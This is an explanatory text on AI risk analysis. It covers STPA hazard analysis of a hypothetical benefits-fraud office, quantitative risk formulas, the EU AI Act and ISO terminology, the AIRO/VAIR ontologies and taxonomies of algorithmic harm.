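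In the other direction, households send documents, make phone calls and file appeals. Caseworkers report how many cases they have closed, and managers report how much money they have saved.

Leveson and Thomas say that drawing the structure can be enough to expose a flaw. In this office, the managers set the threshold but never learn how many of the suspended households were entitled. They could lower the threshold from 80 to 60 and notice only that savings had gone up.

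The program is harder to classify. The handbook reserves "control" for decisions made to achieve a goal, and notes that feedback can trigger a response without being a command. On this view, a score that a caseworker reads is feedback. If the office let the program itself suspend every claim that scores above 95, the program would be a controller.

Leveson and Thomas reassure beginners that confusing the two usually makes little difference, because a later step would find the same problem under another heading. That is probably true for finding hazards, but the confusion matters more for assigning blame. If an office's diagram shows the score as feedback, it also shows the caseworker as the person who decides, even if she has ten minutes per case and a manager who questions every high score she clears.

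Households are at the bottom of the diagram, as part of the process that everyone else controls. An appeal is shown as feedback, with the same kind of upward arrow as a change of address, so the diagram doesn't distinguish dissent, in the Hard Choices sense, from routine information. A claimant can have authority over the office only through a higher body, such as a court, that can give the office orders.

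### Four ways to get one action wrong

An *unsafe control action* is one that leads to a hazard in a particular context and bad enough surroundings. For each control action, the analyst considers four possibilities. The caseworker's power to suspend payment could go wrong like this:

| How the action is unsafe | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The caseworker does not suspend payment when the household has moved abroad and lost its entitlement | H-2 |
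| Given wrongly | The caseworker suspends payment when the household is entitled | H-1 |
| Given at the wrong time | The caseworker suspends payment before an entitled household's deadline to reply has passed | H-1, H-3 |
| Given for the wrong duration | The caseworker keeps payment suspended after the household has proved its entitlement | H-1 |

The context has to describe the real situation. "The caseworker suspends payment because she thinks the household is lying" instead gives a reason for the action, which belongs in the next step. Existing safeguards are not grounds for removing an entry. An appeals panel may restore wrongly stopped payments, but it could be slow, and its existence wouldn't justify designing a caseworker's job to include wrongful suspensions.

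Inverting the entries gives constraints on the caseworker, such as that she must resume payment within two days of receiving proof. The duration category applies only to actions that continue over time. If the office's software treated "suspend" and "resume" as separate commands, the same problem would show up as a "resume" that came too late.

Leveson and Thomas call the four categories "provably complete". Completeness here means only that every unsafe action has a category, which is plausible because someone either gives a command or doesn't, and a command that continues has a beginning and an end. They count the wrong amount as a form of giving the command wrongly, which would cover a caseworker who cuts a payment by too much. An analyst could still overlook the household that has moved abroad, or forget to list "suspend payment" as a control action.

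### From unsafe actions to loss scenarios

A *loss scenario* explains why an unsafe action might happen, or why a safe one might not have its intended effect.

Suppose a cleaner's employer reports a year of her wages in a single month. The program gives her claim a score of 91. The caseworker sees the score but not the wage record, and takes it to mean that somebody has found undeclared income. She writes to the cleaner at an old address, and when nobody replies, she takes the silence as a sign of guilt and suspends the payment.

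The handbook's most common mistake would be to reduce this to a list of "late data", "wrong address" and "unexplained score". Each item looks minor, and the list doesn't show that the wrong address made the score seem more convincing.

A caseworker can also make the right decision without helping the household. If she orders payment to resume on the 2nd of the month and the payment system runs only on the 1st, the household misses its rent even though she and both programs did what they were supposed to.

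Scenarios like these suggest remedies outside the model. Suppose that 400 of the 40,000 households commit fraud, and that the program flags 80 per cent of them (320) and 2 per cent of the honest households (792). If caseworkers suspend every flagged claim, about 71 per cent of the suspended households will be honest. Halving the false alarms would still leave 396 honest households suspended. Continuing to pay until a second source confirms the suspicion would protect far more of them, but it would also mean paying the 320 fraudulent households for a little longer.

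Writing scenarios takes imagination, and beginners can get stuck. In *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, Thomas (2025) proposes a more formal procedure, partly so that reviewers can see what is missing.

The invented office has real counterparts in the Netherlands. In 2020, a court in The Hague ruled against SyRI, a government system that built risk profiles to detect benefit and tax fraud. Later that year, the Dutch data protection agency concluded that a risk classification system had contributed to the childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Many families went deeply into debt, and some had to sell their homes.

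Dobbe analyses the scandal using four conditions for control. A controller must have a goal that includes the safety constraints, be able to act on the process, be able to observe it, and have a model of how it behaves. The Dutch system influenced decisions, but it relied on illegitimate inputs, did not represent what a false accusation does to a family, and had no safeguards against making one.

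Dobbe thinks that the designers would naturally have identified these hazards if their model had included the human side. This may overestimate STPA, because officials who listed only L-2 as a loss could have carried out every step correctly and produced a thorough system for catching fraud.

Even analysts who agree on the losses can reach different results. Carlucci and colleagues say that different people working from the same sources would plausibly draw different control structures and find different hazards. They consider this normal for qualitative methods, which make judgments open to inspection but don't remove them. Leveson and Thomas are more confident, reporting that in a range of comparisons STPA found every scenario that older methods had found and many more, at much lower cost. But STPA is their own method, and field studies of other people using it are a better test.

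### Putting numbers on risk

Analysts using STPA look for the worst case without estimating how likely it is. An office that has found 30 loss scenarios and can afford to prevent only five will probably want to know how likely each one is. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, observes that a qualitative assessment may describe risks only with adjectives, such as "small", whereas a quantitative one calculates probabilities and consequences.

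The classic definition comes from Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. They define risk as a "set of triplets", which answer three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. In symbols,

R = {⟨*sᵢ*, *fᵢ*, *cᵢ*⟩}, for *i* = 1 to *n*,

where *s* is a scenario, *f* its likelihood and *c* its consequences. The benefits office might have one triplet for late wage data, which causes 50 wrongful suspensions a year and costs each household a month's rent. Another might be for households that move without reporting it, which happens 80 times a year and costs the public £2,000 each time.

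The result is a list, so the office doesn't have to decide how many pounds a missed month's rent is worth. The list also keeps a rare disaster separate from a common nuisance, even if their average cost is the same. But it can only include scenarios someone has thought of. STPA could help by supplying scenarios for someone else to quantify.

Estimating probabilities may be the harder part. Leveson and Thomas argue that probabilities require random behaviour with a stable pattern, which software and people don't have. The caseworker, for instance, may become stricter when she gets a new manager. They describe a battery manufacturer that estimated one venting failure in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

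Kaplan and Garrick extended their definition to cover uncertainty and described how to use Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising a probability given new evidence. The office could therefore start with a rough estimate and improve it as cases came in. This method works less well for events that have never happened. Carlucci and colleagues decided against a quantitative model of AI systems escaping human control because there was no accepted way to divide such an event into steps and no past catastrophe of this kind to count.

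### One model in two settings

*Risk Decomposition*, a section of Dan Hendrycks's 2024 textbook on AI safety, first defines risk as probability multiplied by severity. For example, the risk from an icy road is the probability of a crash times how bad the crash would be. A more detailed version adds *exposure*, the extent to which people come into contact with the hazard, and *vulnerability*, how susceptible they are to damage from it. In the flu example from *Summary of ML Safety Course*, frequent contact with possible carriers increases exposure, while old age and poor health increase vulnerability.

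Hendrycks uses "hazard" differently from Leveson and Thomas. He counts an icy road as a hazard for a car. Leveson and Thomas would treat the ice as part of the car's surroundings, and the hazard would be that the car can't keep a safe distance from other objects.

The full formula adds up the results for every hazardous event *h*:

Risk = Σ P(*h*) × severity(*h*) × exposure(*h*) × vulnerability(*h*)

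The following numbers are invented. Two offices use the same fraud model, and it makes the same mistakes in both.

| Factor | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the model wrongly flags an honest household in a year | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Severity of losing a month's benefit without savings, in points | 100 | 100 |
| Exposure: share of flagged households that lose payment before anyone checks | 0.9 | 0.1 |
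| Vulnerability: share of households without savings | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Risk per honest household, in points | 0.9 | 0.04 |

The model is 22.5 times as risky in Office A, and no test of the model alone would show this. The formula also distinguishes between two kinds of remedy, since Office A could reduce exposure by checking claims before suspending them, or reduce vulnerability by offering emergency loans.

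However, multiplying averages can hide who suffers. Households without savings may also have irregular wages, which make the model more error-prone. Suppose that in Office A it wrongly flags 3 per cent of honest households without savings and 1 per cent of the others. The average is still 2 per cent, but the risk is now 0.5 × 0.03 × 0.9 × 100 = 1.35 points, 50 per cent higher than in the table. The office can correct this by calculating the risk for each group separately and adding the results, provided it knows that the groups' error rates differ.

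### The "socio-technical alignment" variable

Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *The Missing Variable*, argue that formulas like these still leave out how well people, technology and organisation work together. They reviewed a selection of standards, textbooks and papers, and found no risk formula with an explicit term for it. They therefore propose one, called "socio-technical alignment" or STA. (Dönmez and Falenska's "sociotechnical alignment" is a different matter.) The new formula is

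R = STA × {⟨*sᵢ*, *fᵢ*, *cᵢ*⟩}.

STA can take any value above 0 and up to 2. A value below 1 means that the parts fit together well and reduce the risk, 1 means no effect, and a value above 1 means that a poor fit increases the risk. It depends on three components:

STA = *f*(STA_tech, STA_human, STA_org)

The technical component covers how clearly the AI system or its developers communicate the system's task and limits. The human component covers operators' competence, knowledge and trust, and the organisational component covers safety culture and training.

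Flehmig and colleagues don't specify the function *f* or measure STA for any system. They do say that all three components must be aligned for STA to fall below 1, which rules out some choices of *f*. If the components used the same scale as STA, values of 0.5, 0.5 and 1.4 would average 0.8, which would count as good alignment despite the serious weakness in the third component. Taking the highest value would avoid this, but then improving the other two components would not change STA.

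Under this range, good alignment could also reduce a risk almost to nothing, while the worst possible alignment could only double it. The paper doesn't explain why an untrained crew could not make an accident five times as likely. It is also unclear what STA multiplies, since the other side of the formula is a list and the paper says only that the multiplication sign "indicates interaction". If STA multiplies the likelihoods, a scenario with a probability of 0.7 and an STA of 1.5 would have a probability of 1.05, which is impossible.

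The paper illustrates the variable with a system for refuelling ships with liquid hydrogen, known as bunkering. An AI system predicts whether escaping hydrogen will, within 200 seconds, exceed the lowest concentration at which it can burn (the lower flammability limit). This gives control room operators time to trigger safety barriers before an automatic emergency shutdown. The paper compares a simple design with one that adds a monitor for the AI system and a check on its input data.

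On the traditional analysis, the additions reduce risk because the AI system misses fewer dangerous leaks, so there are fewer accidents and more completed refuellings. Flehmig and colleagues reply that the additions also make the work more complicated, so risk could rise instead. Operators may not understand the monitor, may need more skill, and may not know what to do when the monitor, the AI system and their own experience disagree.

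This is a good warning, but the case doesn't show that a new variable is needed. Flehmig and colleagues say that these social factors change the probabilities of events in the accident scenarios, such as the AI system predicting the danger. Those probabilities are already part of the triplets, so an analyst who estimated them properly and then multiplied by STA would count the same weakness twice. They acknowledge that the traditional formula can include such factors implicitly, but worry that people will then neglect them. They also accept that the case is not enough for formal validation. For now, the variable is more useful as a reminder to ask three questions than as a quantity.

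STPA can turn the same worry into a problem the company could fix. The operator is the controller, and triggering the barriers is the control action, which can be unsafe if it comes too late. In a hypothetical loss scenario, the AI system predicts a dangerous leak, the new monitor marks the prediction as doubtful, and the operator spends 150 of the 200 seconds deciding which to believe. The company could conclude from this scenario that its operators need a rule about which signal to follow, whereas an STA of 1.3 could show only that something was wrong with the design.

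## Terms for the setting in which a system is used

The two benefits offices used the same fraud model, but the risks differed because they used it in different ways and on different people. A description of the model would not include those differences. A regulator or buyer can compare deployments only if the people describing them record the same facts under the same names.

Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues (2026), in *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance*, illustrate their two vocabularies, AIRO and VAIR, with an invented program called Proctify. It watches students through their webcams during online exams, analyses head position and gaze, and raises an alarm if a student looks away from the screen, leaves the room or has someone else there. Suppose a call centre bought the same program to watch its staff. The software would be identical, but all of these facts would differ:

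| Fact | University | Call centre |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Detecting cheating | Checking that staff watch their screens |
| Domain | Education | Employment |
| Place of use | Students' homes | An office |
| Deployer | The university | The company |
| User | An instructor | A shift supervisor |
| AI subject | Students and anyone else on camera | Staff |
| Level of automation | The program raises an alarm | The program cuts the worker's pay |
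| Human involvement | The instructor decides what to do | A supervisor looks only if the worker complains |

Some of these terms are easy to confuse. The university is the deployer even if none of its managers has ever seen the program running, and the user is whoever interacts with the program. The roles can also overlap. Uber used facial recognition to check that the person driving was the account holder. A driver facing the camera was both a user and an AI subject, and could lose their contract after two failed matches in a row.

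### How the OECD, the AI Act and ISO name these facts

Official definitions of AI systems agree most closely on the machine itself. The OECD defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions. The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that places most of its duties on "high-risk" systems, uses almost the same wording, as shown on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. Both definitions refer to the setting only as the "physical or virtual environments" that the outputs can influence. A US statute quoted in the *Glossary of Terms* (2024) from NTIA, a US government telecommunications agency, describes the system's objectives as "human-defined". The OECD and the Act instead refer to "explicit or implicit objectives", which also covers objectives that nobody wrote down but leaves out any mention of people.

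The OECD covers the setting separately, in a framework for classifying AI systems that it published in 2022. The framework has five dimensions: people and planet, economic context, data and input, AI model, and task and output. Proctify's students would come under people and planet, the university's sector under economic context, and the alarm under task and output. An assessor can use these headings to discuss a system's risks and benefits without deciding who is legally responsible for what.

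The EU AI Act defines roles. A *provider* develops a system, or has someone develop it, and supplies it under its own name. The term *deployer* excludes anyone who uses a system in a personal, non-professional activity. If a parent ran Proctify on a child doing homework, the child would be an AI subject, but there would be no deployer. *Operator* covers both roles, as well as importers, distributors and others. The Act also names stages of supply. One that the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur lists is "placing on the market", which means making a system available in the Union for the first time.

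The third set of names comes from international standards. ISO/IEC 22989, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), defines terms such as "AI developer" and "stakeholder", and the European standards bodies adopted it without changes. A separate ISO/IEC report on trustworthiness defines an AI user as any individual or group that interacts with a system.

This last definition can confuse readers of older documents, because the Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act used "user" for what the final text calls a "deployer". A 2021 commentary on the duties of users is therefore about the university, while the user in the ISO/IEC report is the instructor.

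### The EU–US word list

Governments have also tried to agree on terms directly. The EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence*, first published in May 2023, defines 65 terms in five clusters. The Council's experts chose terms they thought essential to a risk-based approach to AI and useful for cooperation. They then compared existing European and American definitions and picked one, combined them or wrote their own.

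For "safety", the European candidate definition came from machine-learning researchers and concerned accidents caused by problems such as a wrong objective function. The American candidate came from an ISO/IEC document and concerned danger to life, health, property or the environment. The experts chose the American one, which is closer to safety engineering and applies even when the fault lies outside the learning process.

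The entry for "socio-technical system" is less successful. It begins, "Technology is always part of society, just like society is always part of technology", then describes a complex process with social, political, economic, cultural and technological factors. This may be true, but it gives readers no way to decide whether the instructor belongs to the system. Dobbe's definition, which includes artefacts, people and institutions, is more useful for drawing a boundary.

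The experts stated two limits. They did not aim for complete harmonisation, because the two legal systems may need different definitions, and they left out any term that legislators were still discussing. An annex lists 41 of these "pending" terms, among them deployment, user, provider, operator, misuse, harm and risk. The result was a vocabulary for a risk-based approach that couldn't define risk. ("Validation" is on the pending list too, although the main list defines it.)

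The EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council updated its list of AI terms at its April 2024 meeting in Leuven, Belgium (Nextgov, *US, EU update shared AI taxonomy, unveil new research alliance*, 2024). The second edition adds 13 terms and amends 24. It includes the OECD's definition of an AI system and takes its definitions of training data and deepfakes, both previously pending, from the EU AI Act. The list still lacks risk, harm, deployment and user, so the experts evidently could have borrowed more from the Act.

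They had asked outside experts for comments in late 2023 and received 34 contributions. Nobody commented on 24 of the original 65 terms, which they considered evidence of an emerging consensus. With so few contributions, it could equally mean that people had limited time. They also removed comments about pending terms, so comments about "risk" had no influence on the new edition.

The second edition improves the entry on autonomy by distinguishing systems with a human in, on or out of the loop. Usually, a person *in* the loop has to act before anything happens, a person *on* the loop watches and can step in, and a person *out* of the loop can do neither. The list bases the category on people's "meaningful involvement" but doesn't define what makes involvement meaningful. An instructor who must approve every accusation is formally in the loop even if she approves them all without watching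 the video.

At least one government body has used the list. NTIA says its definition of accountability is closest to the Council's, which treats responsibility as part of accountability, whereas the OECD's guidance treats them as separate concepts.

### Conditions that a car can check

According to the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's definition of safety, a system should not endanger anyone "under defined conditions". In automated driving, the term for such conditions is *operational design domain*, meaning those in which a system's designers intend it to work. The term comes from J3016, a standard by the engineers' association SAE International. The conditions can include the type of road, the area, the weather and the time of day. A shuttle bus might run only in daylight, below 40 km/h, on mapped streets without snow. If it starts to snow, the bus has to hand over to a person or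 stop somewhere safe.

For the Tesla in the Florida crash, restricting Autopilot to roads without crossing traffic would have meant enforcing an operational design domain.

Proctify could have one too. Its provider could require a certain frame rate, enough light on the face and only one person in view, and the program could check all three before the exam starts. Other conditions matter as much to the student but are harder to check. The instructor needs time to review each alarm, must not treat it as proof, and must hear the student's explanation before reporting her.

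Some of these conditions can be expressed as numbers. If one instructor supervises a two-hour exam and needs three minutes to review each alarm, she can review 40. With 600 students, she can cope if 5 per cent of them set off an alarm (30 alarms), but not if 10 per cent do (60 alarms). The university could therefore require at most 40 alarms per instructor as a condition of use. It would then know that she had time to watch the videos, but not whether she watched them with an open mind.

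Social conditions also change in response to the system, whereas the weather doesn't. For example, an instructor may stop checking alarms because the first 50 were right. People don't mind much if a bus waits for better weather, but requiring each student to have a room to herself would keep students who share a room from taking the exam.

The provider usually cannot see these conditions either. A draft of the Act that the European Parliament adopted in 2023, reproduced by Digital Policy Alert, would have required a provider's instructions for use to state the "specific geographical, behavioural or functional setting" of a high-risk system. Proctify's maker could have written "supervised university exams in Ireland", but the deployer would have to record how many alarms an instructor in Cork deals with on a Monday morning, because the maker could not have known that.

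### Two definitions of risk

Two vocabularies can define the same word in ways that lead to different work. The Act defines risk as the combination of "the probability of an occurrence of harm and ...". ISO 31073, a standard vocabulary for risk management, defines it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which can be good, bad or both. The possibility that Proctify will deter more cheating than expected is therefore a risk under ISO 31073 but not under the Act.

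The definitions also differ in whose losses they draw attention to. Suppose Proctify leads a university to accuse five honest students out of 1,000, and each loses a year of study but none complains. Their harm counts by itself under the Act's definition, but under ISO's it counts only if it affects the organisation's objectives. A university whose objectives are cheap exams and less cheating may have met both. The two definitions would cover much of the same ground if the university thought to make fair treatment one of its objectives.

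The difference matters because the Act sets only essential requirements and relies on harmonised European standards for the details. The standards bodies have missed the deadline for publishing the full set, and Golpayegani and colleagues consider several ISO standards strong candidates for inclusion. Researchers at the European Commission warned in 2023 that ISO/IEC documents address risk from the organisation's perspective, while the Act aims to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights. A company could therefore follow such a standard carefully and still pay little attention to the people the Act is meant to protect.

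Golpayegani and colleagues therefore wrote a third definition for AIRO. It defines risk as a state of uncertainty associated with an AI system that could cause harm, and describes it by its sources, consequences, impacts, likelihood and severity. The definition takes the concept of uncertainty from ISO and the concept of harm from the Act.

They also split the outcome of a risk in two. A *consequence* is the direct outcome, which affects objectives and may or may not involve anyone outside the organisation. An *impact* is what the consequence does to individuals, groups, society or the environment. A *risk control* can act at any point, whereas ISO's definition ties it to the risk itself. For Proctify, the chain might run like this:

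| Term | In the exam | Possible control |
|---|---|---|
| Risk source | The training data contains few faces with darker skin | Collect more varied data |
| Risk | The program may misread these students' gaze | Test for bias before each exam season |
| Consequence | The instructor receives a false alarm and stops a student's exam | Have a second instructor watch the video first |
| Impact | The student fails the course | Offer a free resit |

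Separating consequences from impacts gives the student her own row, which a record of the university's objectives might lack. Two people filling in the record could reasonably disagree about where one ends and the other begins. If the university's objective is to grade people correctly, a wrong grade is arguably a consequence, and the impact begins only when the student loses her scholarship. AIRO also uses "hazard" for one type of risk source, which differs from Leveson's use of the word.

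### How AIRO and VAIR were built

AIRO, the AI Risk Ontology, supplies the general concepts and the relations between them. VAIR, the Vocabulary of AI Risks, lists particular kinds of these concepts, such as the specific purposes that fall under AIRO's "purpose". Work on both began in 2021, while the Act was still a proposal, and followed the Linked Open Terms method for building ontologies.

The first step was to write *competency questions*, which a finished ontology has to be able to answer. They came in four sets:

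1. Is this system high-risk under the Act?
2. What does its provider intend it for?
3. What must the documentation contain about the system and its risks?
4. What must go into the EU's database of high-risk systems?

For the first set, the team worked out that five facts (domain, purpose, capability, AI user and AI subject) can identify the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act. Detecting prohibited behaviour during tests is one of those uses, so Proctify is potentially high-risk.

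Next, the team collected terms from the Act and used standards to fill the gaps. AIRO has 56 classes (concepts) and 61 relations. Ten of the classes come from existing ontologies. The paper lists other sources for 19 more: five come from Article 3 of the Act, eight from ISO 31073, three from ISO/IEC 22989, two from the ISO/IEC report on trustworthiness and one from an EU regulation on standards. The remaining 27 include domain, purpose, place of use and AI subject, so the team had to find its own wording for much of what describes the setting.

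They then encoded everything in OWL, a web language for ontologies that lets software draw simple inferences. Each definition taken from a source links to that source, so a lawyer who doubts the meaning of "deployer" can trace the definition to the Act.

The team had to repeat this work for seven versions of the Act in just over three years: the Commission's proposal of April 2021, two drafts from the EU's Council, the Parliament's position, a provisional agreement, a corrected text, and the final one of July 2024. ISO also published new standards during this period. The general concepts hardly changed, but the lists under them kept growing, and the single ontology became hard to manage and reuse. The team therefore split it in two, keeping the general concepts in AIRO and the growing lists in VAIR, so that AIRO could stay small.

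The final Act dropped some of the high-risk purposes listed in earlier drafts, but the team kept them in VAIR to make it more complete. This is reasonable for a vocabulary, because people may still want to describe those uses, but a purpose can therefore be in VAIR without being high-risk under the Act. A program needs a separate set of rules to determine which uses are high-risk, and the team has published one.

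Amendments to the law took effect in July 2026, but the wording of "AI system" and "risk" did not change. Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces the consolidated text. The Commission can also amend the list of high-risk uses.

AIRO excludes the risks of general-purpose models because the Act has a different procedure for them. It can describe a chatbot that a university uses to mark essays, but not what the Act requires of the chatbot's underlying model.

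### The exam monitor in plain statements

In its encoded form, a description of Proctify is a series of short statements, each linking two things by a named relation. Put into English, the main ones are:

- AIEduX developed Proctify and provides it.
- A university deploys it, in the domain of education.
- Its purpose is to detect prohibited behaviour during a test.
- Its input is a video of a face, and its output is an alarm about suspicious behaviour.
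- It has partial automation.
- Its user is an instructor.
- Its AI subjects are students and any other occupant of the room.
- It has a risk of inaccuracy for darker skin.
- Bias testing is a risk control.

A regulator could search thousands of such records for partly automated systems that universities use on students without a control for bias, but only if the providers use the shared terms. "Student", "education" and "partial automation" come from VAIR, but the team had to make up its own label for the other occupant. VAIR takes its AI subjects mainly from Annex III, which is about people such as students, so its list doesn't include a flatmate who walks past the webcam. The label for inaccuracy with darker skin is also specific to Proctify. A search would find labels like these only if the record also includes their general class.

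The record also includes a statement that Proctify complies with EU data protection law. It has the same form as the statement about the video input, which is easy to check, but a court could take several years to determine whether Proctify complies. Software can report that the provider has claimed compliance, but it can't infer from the record that the claim is true.

### What VAIR has most words for

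VAIR has 402 classes, which fall into five groups:

| Group | Classes | What they include |
|---|---|---|
| Use of AI | 148 | 118 purposes, 11 domains, 7 levels of automation, 6 types of human involvement, 6 ways to control outputs |
| AI technology | 104 | 32 capabilities, 23 components, 17 techniques |
| Risk | 80 | 44 risk sources, 20 risk controls, 7 areas of impact, 5 impacts, 4 consequences |
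| Documents and standards | 36 | 23 standards, 13 kinds of document |
| Stakeholders | 34 | 17 kinds of operator, 17 kinds of AI subject |

Purposes make up 29 per cent of VAIR's terms, which helps someone deciding whether the Act classes a system as high-risk, since that depends heavily on the system's purpose. VAIR also has 44 risk sources and 20 controls, so it is fairly good for describing what might go wrong and what a provider has done about it.

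VAIR has only five terms for impacts, too few to distinguish many harms as different as a student failing a course, a driver losing his work and a woman not getting police protection. A regulator could therefore search VAIR records much more precisely for causes than for harms. Taxonomies built from real incidents divide harm into much finer categories.

Golpayegani and colleagues say that VAIR is not exhaustive. They included the terms needed to answer their competency questions, and thought that a complete and generally accepted list would need agreement from many more people. The imbalance therefore follows from the questions. If one of them had been "What have systems like this done to people?", the list of impacts would surely be longer.

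### Tests, merger and uptake

In one of its two tests of the ontologies, the team used them to describe three systems: Uber's identity check, Proctify, and VioGén, a Spanish police system for assessing the risk of domestic violence. The terms could express all three. But the team invented Proctify, and it chose the cases partly because they were likely to be high-risk under Annex III, the source of much of the vocabulary. The paper doesn't report whether people outside the team would describe the same system in the same way.

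Second, the team ran automatic checks. The ontologies were logically consistent, and a scanner found that they fully met the FAIR principles, which require data to be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. Another scanner, which looks for common mistakes, still reported some problems at the end. One was a false alarm, and several others came from deliberate choices, such as not restricting what can have a risk. This makes the ontology flexible, but it also means that software wouldn't flag an error if somebody attached a risk to the student instead of to Proctify. These checks can find faults in the structure of a vocabulary, but they can't show whether its categories suit an exam.

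Review by an outside group was a better test of AIRO's content. The group, a community group at the web standards organisation W3C, has maintained the Data Privacy Vocabulary since 2019. This vocabulary provides terms for describing how organisations handle personal data, mainly under the EU's data protection law. AIRO's developers noticed that the two vocabularies overlapped and proposed a merger. The group agreed to extend its scope to AI, then discussed the proposed concepts and accepted them by consensus. It created new extensions for AI and for the Act, and expanded its existing ones for technology and risk.

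W3C's *AI Technology Concepts*, the specification for the AI extension, keeps general AI concepts separate from those that come from the Act, so the general concepts need not change when the law is amended. The merger also suits deployers, since the university could use one vocabulary to describe both Proctify's handling of personal data and its potentially high-risk status. The merger also gives the terms a maintainer, which often can't be guaranteed after a research project's funding ends.

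Golpayegani and colleagues measured uptake by examining the papers and theses that cited their earlier publications on AIRO and VAIR up to July 2026. They excluded studies by the first author, who used an AI model to help summarise the rest and checked its output. They count 121 studies, 63 for AIRO and 58 for VAIR, but ten appear in both groups, so there are 111 distinct studies.

Most of these citations only mention the ontologies as background or related work. Twenty-two studies reused AIRO and eight reused VAIR, for purposes such as compliance checking, documenting bias and analysing incidents. Another 17 citations were for the team's interpretation of the Act, especially the five facts that identify a high-risk use. People can apply these facts without software, so they may be the most portable part of the work. Research groups at IBM and Nokia Bell Labs are among those who have built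 on the work.

Reuse through the Data Privacy Vocabulary is still rare. The team found two studies, and Pandit, who co-authored AIRO, co-wrote one of them.

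## Terms for harm and how they are collected

Taxonomies of harm have far more terms for impacts than VAIR's five because their writers started from harms rather than from a law. They collected terms by reading research on harm, merging existing lists, or coding incident reports. The method strongly affects which harms get a name.

### Reading the research

*Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2023) reviews how computing researchers describe harm. Eight of the eleven researchers who wrote it worked at Google, and the group wanted a taxonomy that a product team with little knowledge of the subject could use to anticipate problems. They define harms as the "adverse lived experiences" that result from deploying and operating a system.

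In February 2022 they began searching an index of computing literature for phrases such as "algorithmic harm" and "representational harm", and found 85 articles. They found another 125 sources by following citations and searching the publications of charities and professional bodies. They excluded 38 that did not fit their criteria or could not be obtained in full, leaving 172.

Two researchers independently recorded how each source described harm and added a new code whenever they came across a new kind. The team merged codes that meant the same thing, such as "physical harm" and "physical injury", and grouped the rest into clusters. If one term dominated a cluster, it became the name. After three rounds of this they had five types of harm, with 20 sub-types:

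| Type | What goes wrong | Example | Initial codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representational | A system reinforces unjust beliefs about social groups | An image search for "unprofessional hairstyles" returns a disproportionate number of Black women | 14 |
| Allocative | A system withholds resources or opportunities from some groups | Advertisers target housing adverts by race, so some people see fewer homes | 11 |
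| Quality-of-service | A system works less well for some groups | Speech recognition gets 35 per cent of words wrong for Black speakers and 19 per cent for white speakers | 10 |
| Interpersonal | A system damages relations between people, or a person's sense of control | A woman's former boyfriend keeps appearing where she goes, and she learns that a second person is using her car's app | 66 |
| Societal | Systems damage institutions, culture, the economy or the environment | Server farms use large amounts of water and fuel | 68 |

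As the last column shows, interpersonal and societal harms account for 134 of the 169 initial codes, so a product team that finds "interpersonal harm" in its product knows very little about the harm until it identifies the sub-type.

Shelby and colleagues report that researchers agreed most on the names of the first three types. But the team had used "allocative harm" and "representational harm" as search terms, because both were already prominent in machine learning. Their search was therefore bound to find many papers that used these names, which probably explains some of the apparent consensus.

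The sub-types also overlap. "Alienation" is a representational harm when a system ignores what someone's membership of a group means, and a quality-of-service harm when a voice assistant makes a speaker feel unwelcome by failing to understand her accent. Shelby and colleagues accept this overlap and found more than one type of harm in about 80 per cent of the articles. They also acknowledge that most of their sources are academic, in English and Western in outlook, and that they left out the work of community campaigners. The taxonomy could not include harms that nobody had published on by July 2022, when they finished recording.

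### Merging existing lists

By then there were many lists of AI risks, but people used the same name for different risks and different names for the same one. "Privacy", for instance, could refer to a model leaking its training data or to a government watching its citizens. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) set out to collect every general framework of AI risks and sort the contents in one way. They have kept the database up to date, and its March 2026 edition holds 1,725 risks from 74 documents.

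The search for the MIT AI Risk Repository returned 17,288 records. The researchers screened 7,945 of them, using machine-learning software to judge when further screening was unlikely to find anything relevant. They read 91 documents in full and included 43. Experts later recommended another 122, of which 31 qualified. The repository's *Repository Update* (2025) announced version 4, which added nine of the frameworks and about 200 of the risk categories.

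Slattery and colleagues picked an existing taxonomy, tried to code the risks with it, and changed it until the risks fitted. They did this twice, once to classify risks by cause and once to classify them by effect.

The *Causal Taxonomy* has three questions. Did a human or an AI system cause the risk? Was the outcome intended? Did it arise before or after deployment? Each question also has an "other" option. The *Domain Taxonomy* has 24 subdomains in seven domains:

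1. Discrimination and toxicity
2. Privacy and security
3. Misinformation
4. Malicious actors and misuse
5. Human-computer interaction
6. Socioeconomic and environmental harm
7. AI system safety, failures and limitations

The coders could place 86 per cent of the risks in the first taxonomy and 87 per cent in the second. Most of the rest were too vague or did not describe a risk. One earlier list, for example, had an entry that read only "Governance - Regulation".

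The causal questions are hard to answer for sociotechnical risks. When a caseworker stops a family's benefit because a program gave the claim a high score, neither the caseworker nor the program caused the harm alone. Slattery and colleagues would code this as "other", along with risks whose source was unclear. This category holds 21 per cent of the coded risks, while 42 per cent are attributed to AI systems and 38 per cent to humans. They admit that the division is a simplification and add that existing frameworks rarely explained how people and systems interact to cause harm.

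These percentages show only how often each kind of risk appears in the frameworks. Slattery and colleagues suggest that regulators could address the human-caused share through training requirements and the AI-caused share through technical standards, but the database doesn't record how likely or severe any of the risks is. The 1,725 risks also overlap, although the paper calls them "distinct". One framework can contribute both "privacy risks" and a sub-category about leaking sensitive information, and the same leak may appear in dozens of other frameworks.

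The Domain Taxonomy also mixes harms with their causes. Environmental harm is damage in itself, while "competitive dynamics" and "lack of transparency" are conditions that make damage more likely. In AIRO's terms, some subdomains are impacts and others are risk sources. This is reasonable for a catalogue of risks, but anyone using it to count harms would need to remove the causes.

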